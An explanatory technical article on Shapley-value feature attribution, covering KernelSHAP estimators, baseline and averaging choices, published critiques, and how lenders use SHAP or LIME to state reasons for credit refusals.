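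Samples are much larger in practice, which reduces the error. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained one prediction from census data 250 times and compared the estimates with the true values. Almost all of the error was random variation between runs, not systematic bias. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, so halving a typical error takes about four times as many. Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest contributions, which would be 0.4 units for the demand forecast.

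Their most effective improvement was *paired sampling*, which adds the complement of every sampled coalition, the set of features the coalition leaves out. Across four data sets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, about 9 times on average. In the three-coalition example, adding the complements changes the contributions from 20, 10, 0 and 60 to 50, 40, 30 and −30, which halves every error.

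*PolySHAP* (2026) explains why pairing works so well. It proves that KernelSHAP with paired samples is equivalent to fitting a richer surrogate that also has terms for pairs of features. The algebra for a single pair shows the idea. Let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be 1 if features $a$ and $b$ are in the coalition and 0 if not. A joint effect of the two adds to the output only when $z_az_b=1$, which no linear surrogate can reproduce. But the difference between the coalition and its complement is

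$$z_az_b-(1-z_a)(1-z_b)=z_a+z_b-1,$$

which is linear. If a model has no joint effects of more than two features, paired sampling therefore finds the exact Shapley values once it has enough different pairs of coalitions. The joint effect in the demand forecast involves three features, so there some error remains until the sample is complete.

### More accurate estimators

It also matters which coalitions are sampled. KernelSHAP uses the regression weights as sampling probabilities, which Musco and Witter call a heuristic choice. This favours very small and very large coalitions. With 100 features, about a fifth of the samples contain either a single feature or all but one. Musco and Witter's own method, Leverage SHAP, picks a coalition size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. *Leverage scores* measure how much each data point can influence a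 regression. The method samples coalitions in proportion to these scores, because the scores are the same for all coalitions of one size and sum to 1 for each size.

Leverage SHAP has a guarantee that KernelSHAP lacked at the time. The number of coalitions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The accuracy of the contributions also depends on how well any linear surrogate can fit the model, so strong joint effects make estimation harder.

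Musco and Witter tested the methods on tree-based models, for which a separate algorithm computes exact Shapley values quickly. The table shows three of their eight data sets, with about ten coalitions per feature. The error is the sum of squared errors in the contributions divided by the sum of squared true contributions, averaged over 100 runs. "Optimized" is the version in the SHAP library, which uses paired samples and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

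| Data set | Basic KernelSHAP | Optimized KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.00025 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.0042 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

All three methods force the contributions to add up to the same total, so checking the total would not reveal how much their accuracy differs. On the California data, their squared errors differ by a factor of more than 100. In terms of square roots, the typical error is about 17% of the overall size of the contributions for basic KernelSHAP and 1.6% for Leverage SHAP.

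Later work mostly extends the same approach. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) observes that the most effective estimators fit a structured surrogate to the model and then report the surrogate's exact Shapley values. PolySHAP replaces the linear surrogate with a polynomial, which can represent joint effects directly, and its estimates were more accurate than those from KernelSHAP or from sampling the orders in which features join. However, according to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, its computing time grows with the square of the number of terms in the polynomial. In a 2025 benchmark that PolySHAP cites, the most accurate methods were a tree-based approximation method, Leverage SHAP, KernelSHAP and the sampling of orders.

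Not every modification helps. Covert and Lee also tried a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which needed about 30 times as many samples as the original on the census data. *Adalina* (2026) cites a constructed example in which a version of this kind does worse than leverage sampling by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or ten for 100 features. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes a different way for KernelSHAP to avoid repeated coalitions, which performs about as well as the existing R package shapr. The paper also gives an easy way to estimate the uncertainty of each contribution. This may be more useful, since a chart of contributions doesn't otherwise show how far to trust them.

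A related result for training data shows that credits can add up to the correct total even when many of them are wrong. *Data Shapley* divides credit for a model's performance or prediction among its training examples. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) proves that a common approximation can, with high probability, leave the prediction from the full data exactly unchanged while making large relative errors in the values of many examples. The number of badly valued examples grows with the cube root of the size of the training set.

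Feature selection can also make the contributions less accurate without changing their total. Lundberg and Lee's theorem requires a regression without a penalty, but Covert and Lee note that the SHAP library allows penalties such as the lasso's. A penalty is useful when most inputs do nothing, and Lundberg and Lee themselves used a lasso in tests that included a decision tree that used only three of its 100 inputs. But the lasso may drop a feature that matters. Suppose it keeps only heat and the holiday, and the software then solves the constrained regression for those two. Heat gets 50 and the holiday gets 40, which still add up to 90, but the event gets nothing.

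### Shapley methods for language and vision models

Shapley values take even more computation for language models, because each coalition requires a new response from a large model. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (*llmSHAP*, 2025) treat parts of a prompt as features. In their experiment, the features were a patient's symptoms, and the value of a coalition was how closely the model's diagnosis from those symptoms alone resembled its diagnosis from the full list. They examined two shortcuts, but neither satisfies the efficiency property, which requires the contributions to add up to the total being explained.

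The *counterfactual* shortcut removes one feature at a time from the full prompt, the same method that made the contributions in the demand forecast total 210 instead of 90.

The *sliding-window* shortcut computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time while keeping all the others present. It then averages each feature's results over the windows that contain it. With windows of two, and the inputs in the order heat, holiday, event and fourth input, the contributions to the forecast are 50, 40, 45 and 0, which total 135 instead of 90. The shortcut also violates symmetry. The joint effect adds 30 to heat's contribution, 30 to the holiday's and 45 to the event's, although all three are equally necessary to it. The event gets more only because it shares the last window with the idle fourth input, so moving a column would change the result.

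Even with the full Shapley formula, contributions can fail to add up if the model's responses are random. In the formula, the output for each intermediate coalition counts positively for some features and negatively for others, and these terms cancel when the contributions are added. If the software queries the model afresh each time, the same coalition can have different values, so the terms no longer cancel. Storing the first response for each coalition and reusing it restores efficiency. However, the explanation then describes only one set of random responses, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several responses per coalition makes the contributions more stable, but if the software draws new averages each time, they still won't add up exactly.

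Another approach trains a second model to predict the contributions directly. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such model, Seq2SHAP, for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Seq2SHAP takes the total shift towards the answer that the vision-language model would give from the text alone, and divides it among the pieces of the question and patches of the image. It takes 0.13 seconds per case, 187 times faster than KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions.

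A trained predictor's outputs don't necessarily sum to the right total, so Seq2SHAP adds the same amount to each of them. This is the equal shift that gave the demand forecast's fourth input 3.75 units. The shift corrects the total, which was then off by about one part in eight million on average, the limit of the computer's precision.

The other properties hold only roughly. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested them on 32 cases with a total of 802 features, measuring the results in standard deviations of the contributions within a case. Features whose effect never exceeded 5% of the total in the sampled coalitions should get almost nothing. They got 0.20 standard deviations on average, against 0.17 for KernelSHAP, though only five features met this condition. Pairs of features with nearly the same effects differed in contribution by 0.19, against 0.41 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP would pass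 both tests with enough samples, so part of these gaps comes from noise in the estimates and the test. Nobody has tested additivity, which would require training separate predictors for different models and combining them.

Seq2SHAP may also agree with KernelSHAP less closely on individual features than their correlation of about 0.99 suggests. The correlation is between summary scores that average the contributions of all the text and all the image patches. Errors in single contributions can cancel in an average, as they can in a total.

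## Choosing the baseline, and whether the Shapley division is fair

KernelSHAP guarantees that the contributions sum to the deviation, but the deviation depends on the analyst's choices. Before computing any Shapley value, the analyst chooses which cases to compare with, which scale to measure the output on, and how to replace an absent feature. These choices can change every contribution, and the four properties don't determine which choices are right.

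### Compared with which cases

In *Shapley Values*, Molnar explains a male Adelie penguin's 0.21 predicted probability of being female in two ways. When he compares the bird with all the penguins in the data, bill length contributes most towards "female", while most other features point to "male". When he compares it only with other Adelies, the main reason for the low probability is body weight. Species differ in size and bill length, so the wider comparison mixes differences between species with differences between the sexes.

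The demand forecast for the hot holiday with an event changes in the same way with the choice of reference day.

| Reference day | Its forecast | Deviation | Heat | Holiday | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Hot day | 120 | 70 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Hot holiday without an event | 130 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

A feature with the same value on both days gets zero, and its share of the joint effect passes to the others. The event accounts for less than a quarter of the deviation when the baseline is an ordinary day, and for all of it when the baseline is a hot holiday. Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence on the baseline correct. They see a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution.

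The average prediction is the usual baseline, but it can be an odd comparison. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that there may be no case whose output equals the average. If all combinations of inputs are equally common, the average demand forecast is 122.5, but the model only forecasts 100, 110, 120, 130 or 190, so nobody who knows the business would expect 122.5 on any day. When background data supply the absent values, each feature's contribution is the average of its contributions against the individual reference cases, so an analyst can look at the separate comparisons before averaging them.

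### Log-odds or probabilities

Many classifiers add up effects in *log-odds*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, and then convert the total to a probability. Suppose such a model gives a reference borrower log-odds of default of −3, late payments add 3, and high debt adds 1. There is no joint effect on this scale, so the contributions are 3 and 1, which sum to the deviation of 4.

In probabilities, the prediction rises from 4.7% to 73.1%, a deviation of about 68 percentage points. High debt raises the probability by 7 points if it is added first and by 23 if it is added after late payments, because the same change in log-odds has a larger effect on probabilities near 50%. The Shapley values are about 53 points for late payments and 15 for high debt. Converting each log-odds contribution to a probability separately doesn't give these values. Log-odds of 3 and 1 correspond to probabilities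 of 95% and 73%, which total more than 100%.

Choosing log-odds or probability as the scale can even change the sign of the deviation. Suppose two reference borrowers have log-odds of default of −4 and 0, or probabilities of 1.8% and 50%. The averages are −2 in log-odds and 25.9% in probability. A third borrower with log-odds of −1.5 has an 18.2% probability of default. This borrower's feature contributions must sum to +0.5 in log-odds but to −7.7 points in probability, so the same prediction is above average on one scale and below it on the other. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting attributions accordingly starts with the model and the exact output being explained.

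### What replaces an absent feature

*Marginal* averaging, the rule already used for background data, fills in the absent features from every case, whether or not the values fit with those already present. *Conditional* averaging uses only cases that match the present values:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

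The two agree when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, credit can move to a feature that the model doesn't use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with two yes-or-no features that always have the same value, like the event and street-closure columns from earlier. Suppose half of all days are event days, and a model returns 1 on those days and 0 on others, ignoring the closure column. The values for an event day are as follows.

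| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no features present | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output with the event present | 1 | 1 |
| Output with the closure present | 1/2 | 1 |
| Output with both present | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution of the event** | **1/2** | **1/4** |
| **Contribution of the closure** | **0** | **1/4** |

Under conditional averaging, the closure gets half of the credit because anyone who learns of the closure can infer the event.

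Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averaging is right for explaining a model. A program's inputs cause its output, and setting the closure input to 1 doesn't change the event input, even if closures and events are related in the city. Averaging over such interventions gives exactly the marginal formula. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and approximated them with marginal ones by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation better than the definition and warn against "improving" it.

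Conditional averaging also has defenders. It can credit a feature the model doesn't use, and Kumar and colleagues explain that this is useful when an auditor wants to know whether a model can act on a protected characteristic it never receives, through a proxy such as a postcode.

Conditional Shapley values are hard to estimate, though. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the features, but conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to the data, all ten features got identical contributions. The noise made every value unique, so fixing any one feature left only the patient whose prediction was being explained. The first feature fixed therefore got the whole deviation, and averaging over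 the orders gave each feature a tenth of it. Treating similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the contributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

Under conditional averaging, adding a duplicate column can also change the other features' Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas. Suppose predicted demand rises by 60 only when a holiday and an event coincide, and each occurs independently on half of the days. On a day with both, the prediction is 45 above the average, and each feature gets 22.5. Adding the closure column, which duplicates the event column and so contains no new information, changes the conditional values to 25 for the holiday, 10 for the event and 10 for the closure. With marginal averaging and a model that ignores the closure, the values stay at 22.5 for the holiday and 22.5 for the event, and the closure gets 0.

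The weakness of marginal averaging is that it runs the model on impossible cases, such as an event day with the street open. Training included no such cases, so the model's output on them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and co-authors that exploits this with a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones.

For tree models on tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal averaging by default, and also discussing conditional values when the correlation is structural, as when two columns are functionally related. Neither marginal nor conditional values are enough for someone who wants to learn about demand itself rather than the forecasting program. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that this requires causal context. Its method intervenes on the other features in the coalition and observes the feature of interest. This requires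 a causal model of the data, or conditions under which ordinary averages give the same answer.

### Many Shapley values for one prediction

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as an argument for any particular set of contributions. The four properties apply to the value function rather than to the model, which is what people care about. In the closure example, conditional averaging formally satisfies the null-feature property because the closure changes the value function, yet it gives a quarter to a column that the model ignores.

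Their criticism goes further for numerical features. If the four properties refer to the model's inputs instead of coalitions, infinitely many rules satisfy them all. Suppose a model cubes the sum of two inputs, which are 5 and 1 in the case being explained and both 0 in the reference case. The output to divide is 216. The Shapley values are 170 and 46. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference case to the actual one, gives 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that with two further requirements, the only rule left is Baseline Shapley, their name for the Shapley value computed with one reference case. Changing a feature's units must not affect its contribution, and if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its contribution.

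The best reply is that the theorem was never meant to choose the value function. Van Batenburg's corrected version of 2025 assumes a given rule for turning coalitions into model inputs, and proves uniqueness for each such rule. This claim is narrower than "the only fair explanation", but it holds. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) tries to repair the link to the model by restating the properties for the model and the data distribution together. A feature must then get zero only if neither depends on it. The drawback is that the contributions no longer sum to the deviation, but to the difference between two products, each the model's output times the probability density of the case.

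Sundararajan and Najmi also object that the contributions can violate symmetry. If a model adds two independent features and both equal 2, they can get different contributions when their averages differ. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value farther from its average does more to move the prediction away from the average prediction, which is what the contributions are supposed to measure.

### Equal shares of a joint effect

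Kumar and colleagues object to additivity because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning for someone reading an explanation. Without additivity, an equal split among the features that affect the output would also be acceptable, and would give heat, holiday and event 30 each. That split is uninformative for a linear model, and Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some non-linear ones. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, all features get equal contributions whatever their values. With inputs of 100, 1 and 0.1, the product is 10 and each feature gets 3.33.

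This is less damaging than it looks, because replacing any of the three inputs with its average of zero removes the whole product, so all three are equally necessary. The example does show that a Shapley value doesn't measure sensitivity, since adding 0.1 to the smallest input doubles the product, while adding 0.1 to the largest barely changes it. Young also derives the same rule without assuming additivity, which answers part of the complaint about that assumption.

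A harder objection is that Shapley values may not give people what they want from an explanation. Kumar and colleagues discuss an example from philosophy in which beetles grow long wings at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people tend to cite the temperature as the explanation, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If the baseline is a beetle with neither mutation at another temperature, the Shapley values are two thirds for the temperature and one sixth for each mutation, as in Shapley's glove market. This ranking agrees with intuition, but someone who wants to know what made the difference may have no use for the mutations' shares.

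Equal sharing is hard to defend as the only fair way to treat a joint effect, and an analyst doesn't have to divide the effect at all. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing to groups instead. For the demand forecast, a grouped explanation could report 20 for heat, 10 for the holiday and 60 for the three features together. This is longer than a list of Shapley values, but it lets the reader decide how to divide the 60.

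### What efficiency costs

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, criticize efficiency. The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions separately for each coalition size, then weights every size equally. Kwon and Zou attribute the equal weights to efficiency and argue that equal weighting does harm when some sizes are more informative than others. WeightedSHAP drops efficiency and learns the weights from data.

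To compare rankings, Kwon and Zou reveal the features of a case one at a time, most important first. After each step, they measure how far the prediction expected from the revealed features is from the actual one, and they add up these errors. In a simulation with a linear model and 100 correlated features, the total error was 1.65 for Shapley values and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. In a fraud data set, the 14 features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest were enough for an AUC of 0.995, where 1 means the classifier separates the two classes perfectly. The Shapley ranking had a lower AUC throughout.

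WeightedSHAP chose its weights to minimise the same total error, which partly explains its advantage on that measure. The measure is also debatable. In one of Kwon and Zou's settings, the model is $0.5x_1+x_2$, and the features have mean zero, unit variance and a correlation of 0.6. For a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the prediction is 0.5. Someone who knows only $x_1$ expects 1.1, an error of 0.6. Someone who knows only $x_2$ expects 0, an error of 0.5. The measure therefore favours ranking $x_2$ first, although knowing $x_2$ leaves the expected prediction at the average of 0. The conditional Shapley values are 0.8 for $x_1$ and −0.3 for $x_2$, which put $x_1$ first. That order seems better for a reader who asks why the prediction is above average.

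Kwon and Zou are right that a ranking doesn't need efficiency, since doubling every contribution leaves the order unchanged. They acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and that users may want different things. Dropping efficiency may not change the order much, since Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* that Banzhaf values, which lack efficiency, often rank features much as Shapley values do. But dividing 90 units among features does require efficiency, and WeightedSHAP does not provide such a division.

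### Credit for features that a rule could omit

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge attributions by logical rules. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule for the prediction. Such a rule is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but no longer does if any value is removed. The two papers prove that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones, and that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

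Suppose an alarm sounds when it detects smoke or heat, each of which is present half of the time, independently of the other. Now there is smoke but no heat. Smoke alone guarantees the alarm, so the absence of heat is irrelevant. The average output is 3/4, so the deviation is 1/4. The Shapley division gives smoke 3/8 and the absence of heat −1/8, because knowing only that there is no heat lowers the chance of an alarm from 3/4 to 1/2.

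That negative credit is reasonable for a comparison with the average, so the dispute is largely about the word "irrelevant". *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several senses in which a feature can have no importance. In the causal sense, a feature has no importance if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. Heat does have importance in this sense, because it sets off the alarm whenever there is no smoke. The null-feature property likewise covers only features that never matter. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) predicts that Shapley values will inevitably lead decision makers to overlook important features, but that depends on how the decision makers interpret the values.

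Zeros for relevant features are more troubling. Suppose the combination of heat, holiday and event cuts demand by 60 units instead of adding 60. Heat's Shapley value is then its separate effect of 20 minus a third of 60, which is zero. But the forecast for the day is 70, and it would be 110 without the heat. All three features are necessary to guarantee a forecast of 70, so heat is relevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. The zero is a correct average of effects that cancel, but a reader who sees only the chart will conclude that heat played no part. Reporting the separate and joint effects avoids this misreading.

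### Predicting what the model would do elsewhere

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general negative result. It covers methods that are linear and complete (the paper's term for efficient), such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, the paper proves that these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The tasks include describing the model near a case, finding features it should not rely on, and advising people how to change an outcome.

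Two models, each with one feature, show how this can happen. Suppose the feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One model is $2x$. The other, which Kumar and colleagues use to criticise the use of Shapley values as advice, is $2-(x-1)^2$. Both models have an average output of 0 and return 2 at $x=1$, so by efficiency the feature's Shapley value there is 2 in both. Raising $x$ to 2 lifts the first model's output to 4 but lowers the second's to 1, so the Shapley value alone doesn't show whether raising $x$ will raise or lower the output.

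This theorem shows that a division leaves out something people often try to read from it, not that the division is wrong. Molnar also warns that a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction, and recommends showing, alongside the contributions, a plot of how the output changes as one feature varies. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the task precisely first. Running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs can then work better than a complex attribution method. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME isn't efficient, but that isn't evidence that LIME does better.

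### How people divide the credit themselves

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee tested the Shapley division against human judgment, assuming that a good explanation should match how people who understand the model explain it. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One task used the sickness score described earlier. In the other, 52 people read about three men who earned money based on their highest score. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5, which the Shapley values divide into $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee report that participants' explanations agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks.

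The study is weaker evidence against LIME than it seems. Both tasks contain joint effects of only two features, and for these LIME with equal weights gives the Shapley values. With the default tabular kernel, and if each man's score is kept in half of the copies, LIME would give about $2.70, $1.70 and nothing in the second task. The disagreement therefore comes from the kernel. The tasks don't test joint effects of three or more features, for which LIME doesn't give the Shapley values even with equal weights. Lundberg and Lee also show only the most common answer, so readers can't see how many people disagreed with it.

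*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a follow-up in which 33 people explained three cases for each of four small models. The models now combined two symptoms into a sickness score using AND, OR, exclusive OR or a plain sum. Shapley values again matched people's answers, but these models also had no joint effects among more than two features.

An explanation that agrees with people's intuition may not help them. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), SHAP explanations agreed strongly with people's own judgments in most cases, and the model was right in nearly all of those. Seeing the explanations had no significant effect on how well people did the task. The estimated effect was close to zero, but its confidence interval included both substantial benefit and substantial harm.

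### What LIME offers instead

LIME's strengths are short explanations and a surrogate that can make predictions. Molnar writes that people prefer selective explanations, and that LIME may therefore suit laypeople better than a list of Shapley values for every feature. But LIME's chart doesn't show how much the omitted features mattered together. Short explanations can also be hard to understand. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, participants said they needed a justification of the inequalities in LIME's labels, and of the SHAP values, to interpret them correctly. They understood SHAP's explanations significantly less well for cases near the boundary between two classes.

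LIME's surrogate model can be used to answer what-if questions. In Molnar's example, a borrower wants to know how much her credit score would rise if she earned €300 more a year. She can get this from the slope for income in a surrogate fitted without binning, but not from a Shapley value. With binning, the surrogate predicts the same effect for a raise into a higher income bin as for a pay cut into a lower one.

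Even then, the answer is only as accurate as the surrogate. For the demand forecast at the default width, LIME predicts that cancelling the event would lower the forecast by 18.5 units, when it would actually lower it by 60. At a width of 0.5, LIME predicts a drop of 46.5. Reading the event's Shapley value of 20 as a prediction of this drop would be just as wrong.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove that no method can avoid such errors entirely when a model is too complex for people to read directly, because no single readable explanation can match the model's output in every what-if case. Their example is a system that recommends 4 units of insulin and assigns 1, 1 and 2 units to three test results. A doctor would expect it to recommend 2 units without the third result, but it may recommend 3. Running the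 model on the changed case is a simpler and more accurate way to answer a single question like this. A surrogate is useful for summarizing many small changes, and users can compare its predictions with the model's before relying on them.

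## Giving reasons for decisions about people

A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. If a model estimated the risk of default, the lender must identify which features were mainly responsible, and LIME or Shapley values can rank them. The applicant sees only a short list of reasons, not each feature's contribution, so it matters to the applicant that contributions are divided unfairly among the features when this changes the reasons listed or their order.

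### From contributions to stated reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The method compares a refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the lender would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their log-odds of default among the features.

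Their illustration uses simulated data on 50,000 credit card customers and a neural network with ten features. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. The reference applicant has a probability of 1.6%, and two refused applicants have probabilities of 29.4% and 85.8%. The table shows the contributions in log-odds, rounded to two decimals.

| Feature | First applicant | Second applicant |
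|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.57 |
| Accounts 30 days late, past 12 months | 0 | 1.85 |
| Accounts 60 days late, past 6 months | 0 | 0.98 |
| Amount past due | 0 | 1.71 |
| Credit inquiries, past 12 months | 1.01 | 0 |
| Credit card inquiries, past 24 months | 0.19 | 0 |
| Four features for balances and credit use | 0.12 | −0.20 |
| **Difference from the reference** | **3.24** | **5.91** |

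The main reasons for the decision about the first applicant are a short credit history and too many recent inquiries (requests by lenders to see a credit record). For the second applicant, three of the four largest contributions concern late payments, so listing all four would give almost the same reason three times.

Nair and colleagues therefore group closely related features and treat each group as a single feature. The second applicant's late payments then contribute 4.48 and the credit history 1.79. Before the grouping, the three separate contributions for late payments added up to 4.55, and the credit history contributed 1.57. A lender that wants a group's contribution therefore has to calculate it directly rather than adding up the contributions of its features, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out.

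The lender then translates the features into reasons that an applicant can understand. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) report in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that lenders often automate this step, but that the translation reflects the lenders' own judgments about what to tell applicants. Many lenders use standard phrases from a sample form in the regulations, such as "length of employment". If a model has hundreds of features, the lender may have to compress a great deal of information into four phrases.

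Contributions that add up exactly don't determine which phrase to use. If a group of features about revolving credit has the largest contribution, the applicant's problem could be a high balance, a low credit limit or heavy use of the limit. The applicant would need to respond differently to each.

### Comparing with approved applicants

A lender can refuse an applicant whose predicted risk is below average. Blattner and colleagues trained lending models on data in which 14.6% of the borrowers with known outcomes defaulted, and used a predicted default probability of 10% as the cut-off for approval. If the average prediction is also about 14.6%, an applicant with a 12% probability is refused, yet the contributions measured from that average sum to about −2.6 percentage points, which is in the applicant's favour. The lender could still list the largest positive contributions, but the total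 would not explain the refusal.

Using an approved applicant as the reference avoids this problem, but the lender must decide how strong that applicant should be. Nair and colleagues use a favourable profile built from the 75th percentile of each feature. The first applicant in their table is 3.24 above this reference in log-odds but only 0.22 above the cut-off. About 93% of the difference that the method divides therefore lies between the cut-off and the reference, which is a much stronger application than the lender required.

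Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because the applicant wants to know where the application fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues' method allows this. One option they mention is the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal, which would also show the applicant the smallest changes needed. However, the boundary is an estimate, and each applicant would have a different reference, which could be hard to explain to customers.

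Nair and colleagues reject LIME for this task because a refused applicant and an approved one may be too far apart for a single local surrogate to cover both.

### How LIME's settings can change the reasons

An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how the choice of method can affect an applicant. A short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5 regardless of the other features, for a total of 9.5. The lender states two reasons for its decision.

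To compare LIME on the same example, suppose that the four features are yes-or-no inputs and that each altered copy keeps each feature with probability one half. The coefficients for credit history and credit use are then each 4 times the weighted share of copies that keep the other feature. The table leaves out sampling noise and the penalty.

| Method | Short history | High credit use | Late payments | Inquiries | Total | Two main reasons |
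|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | late payments, inquiries |
| LIME, width 1.5 (default) | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.94 | late payments, inquiries |
| LIME, width 0.8 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3 | 2.5 | 10.99 | late payments, then a tie |
| LIME, width 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 3 | 2.5 | 12.55 | short history, high credit use |

For the same model and application, both reasons given at widths below about 0.67 differ from those given at widths above about 0.99. Between those widths, credit history and credit use tie for second place, and LIME's run-to-run noise would determine which of them the applicant hears about.

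An unassigned remainder can also change the order of the reasons. Suppose three problems with an application add 36 points to a risk score, but only when all three occur, and a fourth problem adds 10 points by itself. The Shapley values are 12 for each of the first three and 10 for the fourth. LIME with equal weights gives the first three 9 each and leaves 9 points unassigned, so the fourth problem becomes the main reason. This order would stay the same if the coefficients were scaled up to the correct total of 46, or if an equal share of the missing points were added to each.

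However, the Shapley order is not necessarily the right one. In the example with four features, correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting any other single feature. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the lender's record of credit use were wrong, a notice naming late payments and inquiries would give the applicant no reason to check that record. LIME with a narrow kernel would name credit history and credit use, the two features that matter most for this purpose, although its contributions total 12.55 instead of 9.5.

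Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone can also mislead when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. If an applicant has both, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender needs to justify its treatment of joint effects by the purpose of the notice, and they do not propose a single rule.

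### Tests of explanation tools in lending

Blattner and colleagues tested explanation tools on real credit records in a study by FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford. They selected 3,000 applicants whom a boosted-tree model would refuse and asked for the four main drivers of each refusal. Five companies supplied drivers from their own tools, and the researchers added four versions of open-source tools. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME.

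They assessed the drivers in two ways. First, they found another applicant who closely resembled the refused one on the four named features and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it often did, the four features were not enough to explain the refusal. Second, they changed the four features, in a favourable direction where possible, and measured how much the predicted probability of default fell. They used four randomly chosen features as a benchmark for both tests.

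The complex models in the table are boosted trees and a neural network, each with 652 features. The simpler model is a logistic regression with 44. "Signed SHAP" covers the four SHAP tools that picked the features with the largest positive contributions to the predicted risk.

| | Similar applicants approved: complex models | Similar applicants approved: logistic regression | Change in default probability: complex models | Change in default probability: logistic regression |
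|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
| All SHAP | 9% | 8% | −3 points | −5 points |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| Random features | 33% | 27% | 0 points | +1 point |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than random choice in the first test and no better in the second. On the logistic regression, changing LIME's four features lowered the predicted risk more than changing SHAP's. Blattner and colleagues suggest this is because LIME relies on a local linear approximation, which suits a simpler model.

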